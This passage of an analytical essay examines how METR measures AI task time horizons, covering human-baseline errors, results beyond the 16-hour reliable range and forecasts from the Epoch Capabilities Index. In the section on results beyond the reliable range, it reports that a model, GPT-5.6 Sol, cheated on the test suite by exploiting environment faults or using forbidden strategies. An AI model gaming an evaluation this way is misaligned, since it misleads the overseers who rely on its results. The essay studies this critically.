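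Another error works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and people who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

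The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that changes with task length would alter the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the longest tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow.

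Critics also dispute whose time METR should measure. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased, and that many tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, so its times are probably too long for an expert. A horizon of eight hours is therefore closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. More precise timing would not change whose time the reference represents.

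### Results beyond the reliable range

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The result is therefore useful mainly as a lower bound.

The next month, a dispute about scoring made an even larger difference. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the suite more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

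| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes equates finding a loophole with being able to do the work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

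METR published a further update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Strong models are more likely to fail at such tasks, which helps to locate the task length at which their success rate falls to 50 percent. But where the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, METR has extended the scale using a proxy for measured human times, and the evidence that the estimates are right still comes mostly from shorter tasks.

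The update also covers work that a program can't easily score. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such work may be slower than on coding, so a longer horizon on the original kind of task is weak evidence of progress on this work.

### Predicting horizons from a capabilities index

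A cheaper approach is to predict a model's horizon from benchmarks that developers already run. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb for the models METR has tested, in which about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon:

predicted horizon = known horizon × 2^(difference in ECI / 5)

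Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at 4 hours, so the rule predicts 8 hours for a model that scores 5 points higher and 32 hours for one that scores 15 points higher. Naam gives no margin of error for the rule, but the horizons behind it are very uncertain. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is equivalent to five index points under the rule. If the rule also applies to 50 percent horizons, Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours covers more than 13 points.

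Even a small error in the slope becomes important when someone extends the rule. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 4 hours.

| ECI points per doubling | 5 points higher | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 hours | 54 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 6 | 7.1 hours | 23 hours |

Fithian's result gives a reason to expect the slope to change. If 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, a small gain in ability is enough to raise a model's horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, so each doubling in that range takes few index points. Doublings at longer lengths should take more. A single slope fitted to both ranges would then overestimate the longest horizons. This error would add to the usual problem of predicting scores for models stronger than those used in the fit.

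Forecasters have extended the rule anyway. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd used an index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. His figure is above METR's 16-hour limit, so there is no reliable measured horizon to check it against.

Naam uses internal data from AI companies to argue that such estimates are far too high. At 80 percent success, the tasks that models could complete were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's own adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. The horizons predicted from the index were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because the task times are based on different people. METR uses generally skilled programmers, and according to Naam, an expert in a particular field may be as much as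 ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could explain. The comparison is good evidence against reading a predicted horizon as the length of real research task a model can complete. It doesn't show whether the rule correctly predicts results on METR's own tasks, because neither company's data come from that suite.

An index and a horizon can also agree because they share the same error. In a November report on Anthropic, METR used the company's index and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Most of METR's own tasks are also easy to verify, so a close fit between the index and METR's horizon would not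 reveal this error. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

To check the rule above 16 hours, METR would need measured human times for longer tasks. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours apiece would require 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one full-time employee, even if everyone succeeded.
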